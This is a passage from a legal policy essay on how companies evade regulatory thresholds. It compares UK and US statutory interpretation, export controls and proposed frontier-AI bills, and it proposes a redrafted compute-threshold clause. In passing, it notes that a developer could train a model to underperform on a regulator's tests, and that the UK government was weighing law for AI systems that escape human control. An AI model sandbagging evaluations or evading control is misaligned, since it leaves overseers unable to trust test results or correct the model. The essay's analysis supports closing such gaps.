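Purposive reading works less well when a statute consists of a formula. In Mayes v Revenue and Customs (2011), a taxpayer used a scheme that moved money in and out of life insurance bonds to create a large deduction without a real loss. The Court of Appeal allowed the deduction because the statute taxed such bonds by a mechanical calculation that ignored commercial reality, and the judges could find no broader purpose to apply. Graham Aaronson, a tax lawyer whom the government had asked to study tax avoidance, cited this scheme as one that judges could not stop.

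Parliament enacted the General Anti-Abuse Rule in the Finance Act 2013. It lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an "abusive" arrangement, even one that works under the ordinary tax rules. An arrangement is abusive if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable way to act under those rules. The tax authority has to ask an independent panel for its opinion and then prove that the arrangement is abusive. Since 2016 it has also been able to charge a penalty of 60% of the tax at stake.

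The chip thresholds have the same weakness as the formula in *Mayes*. Nvidia's A800 had a link speed of 400 GB/s, and a judge could not read a 600 GB/s threshold as covering it, whatever the threshold's purpose. The General Anti-Abuse Rule would not help either, because it applies only to tax.

### Does purposive reading extend to penalties?

UK judges presume that Parliament uses clear words when it wants to punish someone. In Fisher v Bell (1961), a shopkeeper put a flick knife in his window with a price beside it. Prosecutors charged him with offering it for sale, but under contract law a window display only invites customers to make an offer. The court acquitted him, and Parliament changed the law the same year.

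More recent judges have read criminal statutes more broadly. In R v Z (2005), the House of Lords held that a ban on the "Irish Republican Army" covered the Real IRA, a breakaway group the law did not mention, because Parliament had meant to include the factions using the name. A court that reads laws this way would be unlikely to side with a smuggler who gives a listed company a slightly different name.

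The most useful case for technology regulators is R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health (2003). A 1990 law made it a crime to create or use human embryos outside the body without a licence. It described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists later learned to create embryos by cloning, without fertilisation, and campaigners argued that the law did not cover them. The House of Lords held that it did. Parliament had wanted to regulate all such embryos and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other method.

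A US court that followed the bump-stock ruling might well have decided *Quintavalle* differently. But *Quintavalle* does not let judges extend a statute to any new technology that seems equally dangerous. The Lords stressed that cloned embryos were essentially the same as the embryos Parliament had in mind.

In the earlier example, two companies each perform 6 × 10^25 operations of a training run to stay below a limit of 10^26. If they planned both halves together, a UK judge could add them up under *Ramsay*. The regulator would then have a good case for ordering safety tests, but a weaker one for prosecuting the companies over tests they had already skipped. But if one developer stopped at 9.9 × 10^25, no realistic view of the facts would put it over the limit.

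### How ministers change export controls

The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers control exports of goods, transfers of technology and some related services. They do this mainly by secondary legislation, meaning regulations and orders made under an Act. Most export control orders become law unless the House of Commons or the House of Lords votes to cancel them, usually within 40 days. Neither House can amend them, and the Commons last cancelled any secondary legislation this way in 1979.

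In March 2024 ministers put regulations before Parliament that added quantum computers and some advanced semiconductor technology to the control list, and these took effect about three weeks later, on 1 April. That is slower than BIS but much faster than a delegated act under the EU's AI Act. By convention, ministers wait at least 21 days after presenting such legislation before it takes effect, which gives buyers a short time to stockpile.

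Ministers can also control unlisted goods based on their likely use. In December 2021 they announced that they would widen the military end-use control and apply it to China, and the change took effect in May 2022. The government can now tell exporters that they need a licence for a product because it may be meant for the Chinese military, police or security services. The UK named China in its own legislation, which avoided the dispute over whether the EU's political declaration counts as an arms embargo.

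The 2002 Act may also give ministers more power over rented computing than ECRA gives BIS. It lets them control "technical assistance", which it defines broadly enough to include services used to develop technology. Ministers could argue that renting chips to a Chinese AI developer is such a service. A cloud provider would reply that assistance means expert help, such as training or repairs, not renting out a machine. Ministers would need to make a new order before testing their argument, because existing controls on technical assistance are much narrower than the Act allows.

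### Limits on ministers

A court can quash secondary legislation that goes beyond its parent Act. In Ahmed v HM Treasury (2010), the Supreme Court struck down orders that froze the assets of suspected terrorists. The Treasury had made the orders under a 1946 Act that let the government do what was "necessary or expedient" to carry out United Nations decisions. The Court held that such general words did not authorize such a severe interference with basic rights.

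Like the US major questions doctrine, this principle requires clear words, but UK courts apply it to interference with fundamental rights rather than to matters of vast economic significance. An AI rule would not face extra doubt just because it was expensive.

The government also recovered quickly from *Ahmed*. Two weeks after the judgment, Parliament passed a temporary Act to restore the freezes. In 2001, Parliament had banned human reproductive cloning less than three weeks after a trial judge ruled that the 1990 law did not cover cloned embryos. A UK government normally has a majority in the Commons, so it can often get the law changed when it loses in court. A defeat is therefore less serious than it would be for a US agency that depends on a divided Congress.

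Judges sometimes read an old power broadly. Estates Gazette's *R v Secretary of State for the Environment, Transport and the Regions* reports a challenge to a 1999 order that limited rent increases. The Court of Appeal held the order invalid because it thought Parliament had granted the power only to fight inflation. The House of Lords disagreed and allowed the government's appeal.

Ministers must also use a power for the purposes of the Act that grants it. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers in south-east England complained that a milk board's prices were unfair to them. The minister could send the complaint to a committee but refused, partly because he feared political trouble if the committee agreed with the farmers. The House of Lords held that he could not use his discretion to frustrate the Act and told him to reconsider. He then sent the complaint to the committee,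 which supported the farmers, but he rejected its advice. A company that wins in court can therefore get a new decision without getting the result it wants.

The 2002 Act lists the purposes for which ministers may normally impose controls, including national security, regional stability and the prevention of human rights abuses. A chip control that ministers imposed only to protect a British manufacturer would be open to challenge.

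Published policy restricts ministers too. In R (Lumba) v Home Secretary (2011), the Supreme Court held that the government acted unlawfully when it detained foreign prisoners under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. Long practice can have a similar effect. The tax authority had accepted late claims from Unilever for about twenty years before it suddenly enforced the deadline, and in 1996 the Court of Appeal held that this was unfair. A UK regulator that had told companies a workaround was lawful would therefore face much the same fair-notice objection as a US agency.

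Unlike ECRA, the 2002 Act does not exempt export controls from ordinary court review, and both companies and campaigners can sue. Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged the government's licences for arms sales to Saudi Arabia. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted unlawfully because it had not assessed whether past Saudi airstrikes in Yemen broke humanitarian law. The government redid its analysis and resumed licensing in 2020. A group that thought ministers had licensed chip exports in breach of their own published criteria could bring a similar case.

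### AI legislation in late 2026

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, finds that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and developers cooperate voluntarily, so they can refuse a test without needing a design-around. The committee identifies ten gaps, including the lack of powers to demand access to models, require incident reports or halt a release.

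*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's statement to Parliament, shows how much AISI's access to models depends on goodwill. Officials had spent weeks talking to developers and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists and was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

On the same day, 12 October, Narayan promised in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary." The government planned to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords and mainly protects services such as hospitals and water supplies. It was considering how the law could deal with serious AI incidents, near misses and systems that escape human control.

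Later that month the government proposed a new clause. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalize those that refuse. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data center used its model. Smith objects that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it.

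Her complaint is fair, because broad powers over foreign companies deserve more scrutiny than a late amendment gets. If the government's power under the clause depends on who uses a model, a developer might also try to escape it by refusing to supply its model to essential services. That would be harder with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

By December ministers were playing down the prospect of a dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wanted to agree on common safeguards first, through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. On 6 December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He said such a law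 was "not something any one country could pass" and warned that it could cut Britain off from the newest models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026).

Some evidence supports his concern. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. But the UK had no frontier AI law at the time, so other rules or commercial decisions must explain at least part of its figure. Reynolds's argument also applies less to incident reporting than to compulsory tests before release, since a duty to report an accident need not delay a launch.

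Responsibility for AI policy has also moved. The government disbanded its science and technology department in July 2026, and members of the House of Lords asked what this meant for AI funding and strategy, according to Saran (2026) in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

Without a dedicated law, existing regulators would have to act under statutes that Parliament wrote for other purposes:

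| Regulator | What it can act on | Gap that a developer could use |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | Mergers, competition and misleading sales practices | A dangerous model may raise none of these problems |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Illegal and harmful content under the Online Safety Act 2023 | As passed, the Act could miss a chatbot that only talks to one user at a time |
| Data protection regulator | Use of personal data to train or run a model | It has little power over risks that do not involve personal data |
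| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Software intended for medical use | A developer can market its model for general use |
| Financial Conduct Authority | Use of AI by banks and other financial firms | The developer is usually outside its direct supervision |

None of these regulators has a general power to make a developer test a frontier model before release, or to stop the release because the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

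## How could a law let an AI regulator keep up with evasion?

In early December 2026, no federal statute specifically required US developers to test frontier models before release. Three proposals in Congress would require it. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026, counts computing in a way that would catch many split training runs, but the regulator could only raise the bill's thresholds, not lower them. A regulator could keep up with evasion better if the law also let it lower thresholds, cover models based on their capabilities, and disregard artificial arrangements.

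### What a US regulator can use now

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A company that misses the deadline breaks a promise, but no law requires it to hire an auditor.

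Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, so it could pursue a company that advertised an outside audit and never arranged one. A company that promised nothing would be harder to pursue. The FTC would have to show that releasing an untested model was "unfair", meaning that it was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh.

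General wording can also make an order unenforceable after the FTC wins a case. In 2018 an appeals court set aside an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable data-security program, because the order was too vague. An order to make a model "reasonably safe" could fail for the same reason. If the FTC relied on the word "unfair" to set up a testing system for all frontier models, it would also face the major questions doctrine.

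The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) gives the government more specific powers. One section lets the President require reports from companies to study whether US industry can support national defense. President Biden relied on it in an executive order on AI in October 2023, and in September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to carry out the order. The rule would have required quarterly reports from owners of very large computing clusters and from developers that were training, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The reports would have covered training plans, the security of model weights and the results of safety tests.

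BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal stalled. Critics had doubted that the Defense Production Act (DPA) covered the rule. BIS had traditionally used its DPA power to survey particular industries, and the critics saw a permanent reporting duty on AI safety as different. But Hyperdimensional's July 2024 essay *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* argued that the DPA "unambiguously allows" basic reporting.

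The essay has the better argument for reports on computing and security, since the military buys AI and the section expressly mentions reports. The connection to the military is weaker for results from tests of, say, a chatbot's advice to consumers. In any case, the section only lets the government collect information. BIS could have learned that a developer had stopped just below 10^26, but it could not have ordered a test. The power also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

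The greater concern in Hyperdimensional was what would happen after the reports. An official who dislikes a company's safety practice could say so by email, and the company might change it without anyone making a rule that a court could review. This is a drawback of leaving a regulator with weak formal powers.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since proposed a revised version without him. The July text shows how much depends on a few definitions.

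The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If two companies each perform 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model, the second company's version counts as 1.2 × 10^26. The bill might also cover the first company, because its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who "initiated the training of" a frontier model.

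The second company could argue that a developer is a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. That reading is weaker, because the bill counts earlier work on the model. But it has some appeal, because the other reading would also make a frontier developer of a small firm that slightly adapts someone else's frontier model.

The heaviest duties depend on money as well as computing:

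| Class of developer | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

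A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending figure, so a company that spends $12 billion on research and sells nothing stays in the lowest class. An earlier draft defined a frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a developer with no revenue escaped altogether. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out the gap in that draft and gave Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, as the example. The July bill narrowed the gap by moving the revenue test up a class. Dropping the test would close it, since spending is a better guide to what a company can build.

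The bill adds up the revenue and spending of affiliates, so that a developer can't evade the law by dividing itself into small companies. But it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls or is controlled by another "through an intermediary". The usual legal formula is "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the bill covers a grandparent company but not a direct parent. A judge might reject that reading as absurd, but a company could still argue for it for years. The regulator could not correct the mistake, because the bill gives it no power to define "affiliate".

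The definition of "deploy" leaves another gap. A developer must publish its report when it deploys a model, but giving a model to outsiders for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count as deployment. Developers need that exception to hire testers, but a company could also use it to open a "research preview" to millions of people and say that their feedback was the purpose.

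The bill has no general ban on evasion. Its strongest protection against workarounds is in the section on emergencies, which lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A suspension order would also bind the developer's affiliates, its successors and anyone who knowingly helps them. It would cover versions of the model that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, as well as later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. A company could not escape the order by renaming the model or training a smaller one to imitate it. But the Secretary can suspend only frontier models, so the power would not cover a dangerous model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

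### Thresholds that only go up

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the regulator's rulemaking power under the July bill as "narrow". A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to propose each rule and take comments on it. The Under Secretary could define what counts as a substantial modification, set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and "increase" but not reduce the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending.

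This limit conflicts with the bill's instructions to the Under Secretary, who must choose thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, as they are under the EU's AI Act. If they halved the computing needed each year, a model that once took 1.2 × 10^26 operations would take 3 × 10^25 after two years. That is less than a third of the threshold, and the Under Secretary could not cover the model by rule.

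The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small developers that no official would extend the law to them. The spending figures already provide much of that reassurance, since few small firms spend $1 billion in three years. A floor would be a better safeguard. For example, Congress could let the regulator move the compute threshold anywhere above 10^25 operations and reserve for itself the power to set it lower.

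The July bill also delays every change to a threshold by at least 180 days. A delay gives companies time to prepare for new duties, but it makes little sense here because a higher threshold would only free them from duties.

Courts would review the Under Secretary's rules under the APA and find the best reading of the statute for themselves. Emergency orders would have their own system:

- A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing within the department, where the Secretary must justify the order. No court can review it yet, except for constitutional claims.
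- A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
- Only the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., can review a final order. It can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or "not in accordance with law".

The bill makes this section the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who tried to do so by email would be acting unlawfully, and the developer could sue. That answers much of the worry in Hyperdimensional about informal pressure, although a company that wants government contracts may still choose not to sue.

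### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would turn what they call the Trump administration's current approach into law. A licence requirement strengthens the regulator because a company must submit a model before selling it. But it also gives companies more reason to keep their models outside the definition of an advanced model, so that definition needs to be harder to design around than one in a law that only required reports.

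The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft backed by two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even within the company. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, could also impose limits on how fast companies' models gain capabilities or on the "inputs" to development.

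Those powers would help against evasion. An evaluator inside the company might see that a small model for sale came from a large private one, which an outsider could hardly discover. A limit on inputs could apply to a company's work as a whole, so the company could not avoid it by dividing the work among several models. Congress would also have clearly authorized a very large power, as the major questions doctrine requires.

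Hashim and colleagues see delay as the draft's main weakness. The Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost at once, but most other measures would not apply for 18 months. Companies would have that long to organize their business to fall outside the law's wording.

A shortage of money or staff could limit all three proposals. In a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a testing requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It adds that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on private verifiers, while SAFE relies on the government's own staff. If the evaluators have a backlog, companies may fairly complain about delay, and officials will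 be tempted to pass models they have barely examined.

### Should Congress bring deference back for AI?

The New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference* recommends that Congress "at least partially codify Chevron". Hyperdimensional agrees that Congress could do so but opposes it, arguing that judges should resolve unclear laws even on technical subjects.

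Congress can name the terms that the agency may define, which would achieve most of the benefit of telling courts to defer on every question, with less legal risk. Under Loper Bright, judges must respect an express delegation, whereas a general instruction to defer would invite a constitutional challenge that Justice Thomas has already said he would support.

Congress expressly told the FCC to define "the public switched network", but the Sixth Circuit still refused to let the agency update the definition to cover internet addresses. An AI law should therefore say that the agency may define "training", "release" and "affiliate", and may revise those definitions as technology and business practices change. Judges would still decide the outer limits of those definitions. For instance, the agency could not define "release" to include an employee's private experiment, but it could decide whether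 a research preview counts.

This power is most useful against a workaround that exploits one unclear word. It would not have helped against Nvidia's A800, because a limit like 600 GB/s is unambiguous. To stop that kind of workaround, the agency needs the power to change the limit.

### Standards based on capability

A numerical threshold can also measure the wrong thing, however often the agency updates it. A law could instead cover any model that can do certain things, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon, so that a developer could not escape it by using less computing. The EU combines the two methods. It presumes that models above a computing threshold are covered and lets the Commission add others.

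US drug law has used a similar combination since the 1980s. Chemists avoided bans on listed drugs by slightly changing the molecules. In 1986, Congress responded by banning any substance whose structure and effects were both substantially similar to those of a banned drug, if the seller meant people to consume it. Sellers then labelled their products "not for human consumption". In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the seller knew either that the drug was controlled or what features made it similar to a banned one. The effects-based standard stopped sellers from avoiding the law just by changing a molecule slightly, but prosecutors still had to argue about chemistry and knowledge in case after case.

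An AI regulator would have similar difficulties. Test results depend on who runs the tests and how hard they try, and a developer could train a model to do poorly on the regulator's questions. A developer also can't be sure before training whether its model will qualify. These problems are smaller if a developer's duties start only after the agency designates its model. The developer then knows what it must do, and a court can review the agency's technical judgment under the lenient test judges apply to such findings.

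Definitions of harm can also create gaps. The July FRONTIER bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, could come from a "single incident". The earlier draft did not require a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A model that helped criminals steal $10,000 from each of a million people would cause $10 billion in damage, but a developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident.

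### What happened to Dodd-Frank's ban on evading swaps rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is the best-tested American model for a ban on evasion in a technical field. It regulated swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or the price of oil. Bankers can easily redraft such a contract to fall outside a definition, so Congress told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to further define "swap" and related terms to include transactions and entities "structured to evade" the law. Congress also let the CFTC apply the law to some foreign activity to prevent evasion, and doubled the penalty for dealers who knowingly or recklessly evade the duty to put swaps through a clearing house.

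The CFTC's 2012 rules treat a deal as a swap if the parties "willfully structured" it to evade the Act, whatever they call it. A separate rule prohibits conducting activities abroad to willfully evade the swaps provisions. The CFTC explained that it would look at whether the parties had a legitimate business purpose, and that thinking about the cost of regulation did not by itself prove they lacked one, so ordinary planning remained lawful.

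The best-known use of the evasion rule came more than ten years later, in March 2023, when the CFTC charged Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, with offering derivatives to Americans without registering. The agency alleged that Binance told American customers to hide their location and to trade through companies set up abroad, and it also charged the company with willful evasion. Binance settled in November 2023 and agreed to pay the CFTC $2.7 billion. Because the case settled, no appeals court ruled on how far the evasion rule goes.

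Binance's conduct was mostly covert. The CFTC responded differently to two large workarounds. In October 2012, as the new rules began to apply, the exchange operator ICE converted its energy swaps into futures, which had lighter rules in some respects. The CFTC held a public meeting on the trend but did not treat it as evasion. Later, American banks stopped guaranteeing swaps made by their foreign subsidiaries, because the CFTC's guidance used the parent company's guarantee to decide which foreign deals it covered. The CFTC responded in 2016 by making its collateral rules cover foreign subsidiaries whose accounts the American parent consolidated with its own, with or without a guarantee.

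This record suggests that a ban on evasion adds less than its wording implies. The CFTC used its ban against a company that hid its customers, but responded to a public workaround by rewriting the rule, as BIS did with Nvidia's chips. The ban may still have deterred some evasion, which would not appear in the record.

An AI law could improve on both Dodd-Frank and ECRA by defining evasion. ECRA's ban leaves it unclear whether designing a product to fall outside the rules counts. A clearer clause would let the agency disregard any step whose only substantial purpose is to avoid a duty. It would also specify that training a model with less computing is not in itself evasion.

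### Acting first and taking comments later

ECRA lets BIS act without notice, but it also removes most court review. Congress could let an AI regulator act as quickly while keeping its rules open to court review. The regulator might issue a rule that takes effect at once and take comments for the next 60 days. The rule would expire after a year unless the regulator had answered the comments and issued a final version. Companies could sue under the APA from the day the rule took effect.

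The drug laws again offer a precedent. Congress let the Attorney General ban a new drug temporarily, without the usual lengthy procedure, to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), even though breaking the temporary ban is a crime.

Letting a rule take effect immediately is most useful when advance notice would give a developer time to rush out a model before the agency lowers a threshold. It is much less useful for a change in the form of a yearly report, so a law could limit the fast procedure to cases where the agency explains in writing why notice would defeat the rule's purpose.

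A law can also schedule reviews so that thresholds don't go out of date before anyone looks at them. The July bill requires a review of safety-framework rules every year and of thresholds every two years, and the Under Secretary must publish the reasons for each decision on thresholds. Two years is a long time in AI. It would be better to review thresholds every year, and sooner whenever the agency learns that a model just below the threshold performs like those above it.

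### How much power may Congress hand over?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, so a company could argue that a law with adjustable thresholds gives too much of that power to an agency. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) makes that argument hard to win. Congress had told the FCC to collect enough money from telephone companies to bring communications services to rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, but had not set a rate or a cap. The challengers argued that this unlawfully handed the FCC the power to tax.

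The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency should pursue and the boundaries of its power. The word "sufficient" met both requirements, because it meant the FCC could not collect less or more than the program needed. The law also listed the kinds of services to support and described them as "an evolving level" that the FCC must update as technology advances. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, thought these limits were too loose to control a tax.

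An AI law would compare well with that statute if it told the regulator to cover models that present a defined catastrophic risk and listed what to consider when setting the figure. It would also avoid Gorsuch's main concern, because it would not involve a tax. A law that let the agency regulate "any AI model as it sees fit" would risk being struck down, because it would state no policy and set no boundary.

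Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but noted that Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine already guard against excessive delegation. Drafters should therefore state clearly what the agency may do. Even when a delegation is constitutional, a court can reject an agency action that the statute doesn't clearly cover.

The ruling also affects how much power a law can safely give private verifiers. A private company worked out the figures for the FCC's charge, and the Court accepted this because the FCC made the final decision. Under the July FRONTIER bill, a verifier recommends corrections and can report an imminent danger, but only the Secretary can suspend a model. A licensing law that let a private verifier refuse a release without an official's decision would be easier to challenge in court.

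### Certainty, overreach and industry influence

Flexible laws make planning harder for developers. They may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and they need to know beforehand which duties will follow. Congress could reduce this uncertainty by letting a developer describe a planned arrangement to the agency and receive a binding answer within, say, 30 days. It could also make new definitions apply only to conduct after they are published. Some uncertainty would remain for companies that choose to operate very close to the limits of a definition.

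A second worry is that officials will use broad powers for other ends, such as punishing a company whose model offends the President. The danger is real, since BIS has granted export licences in return for a share of revenue. A law could reduce the risk by banning conditions unrelated to safety, requiring officials to publish their reasons and allowing ordinary court review. It could also make restrictions expire automatically, so that an official would have to justify renewing them instead of leaving the company to fight them. These safeguards would not stop a determined administration, but they would give the company a stronger case in court.

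Industry influence works against such a law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were. Developers know more about the technology than Congress does, so lawmakers will keep asking for their help. The New Lines Institute itself recommends that an AI agency coordinate with the industry.

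Rules that an agency can change give companies a permanent reason to lobby it. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which supports the use of private verifiers, argues in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that "freezing" perfect rules in a statute "won't work". He is right about the speed of change, but a power that can only loosen the rules makes them flexible only in the industry's favour. Companies can press the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds, but nobody can ask for them to be lowered.

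Private verifiers have a similar problem, because the developers they assess also pay them. The July bill requires them to disclose their funding and lets the Under Secretary revoke their licences if their methods become obsolete. But it protects them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless someone proves willful misconduct. A verifier that carelessly misses a danger could therefore lose its licence but would generally not have to pay damages.

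### Redrafting a threshold clause

Suppose Congress starts with this sentence: "A developer must test any model that it trains using more than 10^26 operations before releasing it."

Five workarounds are easy to find. Two companies can each perform 6 × 10^25 operations on one model. A developer can call its release a research preview. It can train a private model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sell only a small model trained on the private model's outputs. It can use better algorithms and stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. Or it can release two models, trained separately with 6 × 10^25 operations each, and a free tool that lets customers merge them.

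| Change to the clause | Workaround it catches | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Count all training of the model, "whoever carries it out" | The run split between two companies | A small firm that adapts a tested model must test it again |
| Replace "releasing it" with "letting the public use it" | The research preview | Use by a few large customers may not count as public |
| Count the training of any model that supplied most of the training data | The small model that learned from a private one | The developer mixes in enough other data to stay below "most" |
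| Let the agency raise or lower the figure by rule | Later models trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations | Developers aim just below the new figure |
| Let the agency add a model that performs like those above the figure | The model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and probably the small model | The agency has to find and test the model first |
| Let the agency disregard steps with no substantial purpose except avoiding the duty | The two models with a joining tool | The developer claims that customers wanted two models |

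With these changes, and with two additions for small firms and large customers, the clause might read:

> A developer must test a model before letting the public or any paying customer use it if (a) training the model took more than 10^26 operations, or another number that the agency sets by rule, or (b) the agency finds that the model performs like those covered by (a). The count in (a) includes training carried out by anyone, and the training of any other model that supplied most of the model's training data. A developer that adapts a tested model need test only the effects of its changes. The agency may disregard any step that has no substantial purpose except avoiding this duty.

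The redraft is more than five times as long as the original, and lawyers can dispute every phrase it adds. "Supplied most of its data" will probably cause the most disputes, because a developer can measure data by file size, by number of documents or by its effect on the finished model. Congress should let the agency define that phrase and choose the measure. Congress should also limit the redraft's last sentence to orders about future conduct. The developer with the joining tool would then have to test the combined model once the agency acted, but would not owe a fine for copies customers had already downloaded.
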